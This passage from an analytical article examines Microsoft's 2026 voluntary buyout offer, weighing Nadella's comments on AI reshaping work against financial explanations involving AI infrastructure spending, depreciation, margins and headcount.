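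Hood's guidance for the quarter to December also gives some reason to doubt that Microsoft expected 18,000 departures. At $343,000 each, they would cost about $6.2 billion, more than 6% of the revenue she forecast for that quarter, when most of the expense would normally fall. Yet she expected operating margins, the share of revenue left as operating income, to be only slightly lower than a year earlier. This is a rough test, because at $100,000 per person the total cost would be $1.8 billion, which would fit that guidance more easily.

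### Choice, flexibility and "agency"

Coleman's memo presented the offer as a way to give employees a choice and teams flexibility. Nadella explained it more fully on 18 November at the DealBook Summit, a business conference run by The New York Times. The main aim, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft CEO explains why the company offered 60,000 employees buyouts* (2026), was that "at least everyone felt like they had agency in making choices".

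About 163,000 employees did not get the offer, so "everyone" is an exaggeration. Those who did could already resign, like any other employee, but Microsoft offered them money to do so and set a deadline for deciding.

Nadella made the remark while explaining how AI was changing work at Microsoft. The example at the summit was the team behind Cowork, an AI agent in the Microsoft 365 office applications. The team has 11 developers, who direct AI agents that do most of the work, according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team* (Arshad, 2026). Nadella acknowledged that reorganising a company in this way was hard. KIRO 7 reports that Microsoft made the offer partly because not every employee would want to change how they work.

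Nadella's comments are hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement to KUOW in October that AI was not driving the buyouts. The two are compatible only if "driving" means that software is taking over the jobs of the people who leave. Nadella described a less direct connection, in which AI changes the work and the offer gives people who dislike the change a way to leave. His comments deserve more weight than the spokesperson's because he is the chief executive and spoke on the record and at some length.

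Nadella went further in an interview with Gergely Orosz for the software engineering podcast *The Pragmatic Engineer*. Orosz asked whether the voluntary buyouts could eventually give way to layoffs driven by AI. Nadella said he wished he could say "it'll all be the same", but "I cannot." He said Microsoft wanted its 200,000 people to flourish and even to grow in number, but they would have to be "configured in different ways".

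In the same interview, Nadella admitted that not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" about AI, and told people who felt professionally stuck in their team, "You can vote with your feet." Arshad takes this as a message to employees who don't want to adapt. The quotation reads more naturally as advice to people whose teams are adapting too slowly. If those people took the offer, Microsoft would lose some of the staff keenest on the changes Nadella wants. It would be better for the company if they moved to another team, which "vote with your feet" could also mean.

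### AI spending and profit margins

Outsiders mostly gave financial reasons for the offer. According to Millward, the investment bank KeyBanc said Microsoft was trying to preserve its margins as the cost of AI infrastructure rises. The Seattle Times, which Tsai quotes, reported that Microsoft was trying to control labour costs while avoiding layoffs. Moran had made a similar argument about the spring programme, telling Munis that buyouts were becoming more common because AI and financial pressures had led businesses to decide they needed fewer employees.

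News reports give very different figures for Microsoft's spending, because they cover different periods and count different things.

| Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $115.9 billion | Year to 30 June 2026 | Spending on property and equipment |
| $145.3 billion | Year to 30 June 2026 | Projected capital expenditure |
| $45.2 billion | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | Capital expenditure |
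| About $170 billion | Calendar year 2026 | Forecast capital expenditure |

The $115.9 billion is the best figure for a full year, because Microsoft had already spent the money and the figure matches a standard line in its accounts. It was 79% more than the $64.6 billion of the year before. Microsoft's figure for capital expenditure is normally higher because it includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. None of these amounts is for AI alone, though data centres and their chips account for much of the total.

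Microsoft's margins were not under visible pressure when it made the offer. In the year to June, it earned $155.2 billion in operating income on revenue of $331.8 billion, a margin of about 47%. In the following quarter, the margin was nearly 50%, and operating income grew faster than revenue.

The pressure comes later because companies spread the cost of a building or a chip over the years they expect to use it, as depreciation, rather than deducting it all from profit in the year they buy it. About three-quarters of the $45.2 billion, or about $34 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to 陆. If the equipment lasts six years, this one quarter's purchases will reduce profit by around $5.7 billion a year. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

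The savings from the offer are small by comparison. If 3,000 people left and Microsoft replaced none of them, it would save $750 million a year, assuming each had cost $250,000 a year in salary, stock and benefits. That figure is probably too high for staff in India. The savings would add less than 0.25 percentage points to Microsoft's margin and equal about an eighth of the yearly depreciation from that one quarter's equipment.

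So the offer alone could do very little to pay for data centres. KeyBanc's explanation better fits the whole series of cuts since 2025, and the offer was a minor part of those. The bank also said that revenue per employee had risen from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in a year. The $1.5 million figure matches Microsoft's published revenue and headcount, but $1.1 million looks too low. Based on the same sources, the earlier figure was probably about $1.2 million, which still leaves a large increase.

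Joseph Phillips, the Seattle University economist, doubts that Microsoft was planning a major workforce reduction. He told John that the company grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to 228,000 in 2024, and had close to 220,000 in October 2026. It had announced about 20,000 layoffs since 2024 but had shrunk by only about 8,000 employees, so it must have hired about 12,000 more people than it lost through resignations, retirements and other departures. If it also replaces many of the people who take the Voluntary Exit Offer, most of the $750 million saving will disappear.
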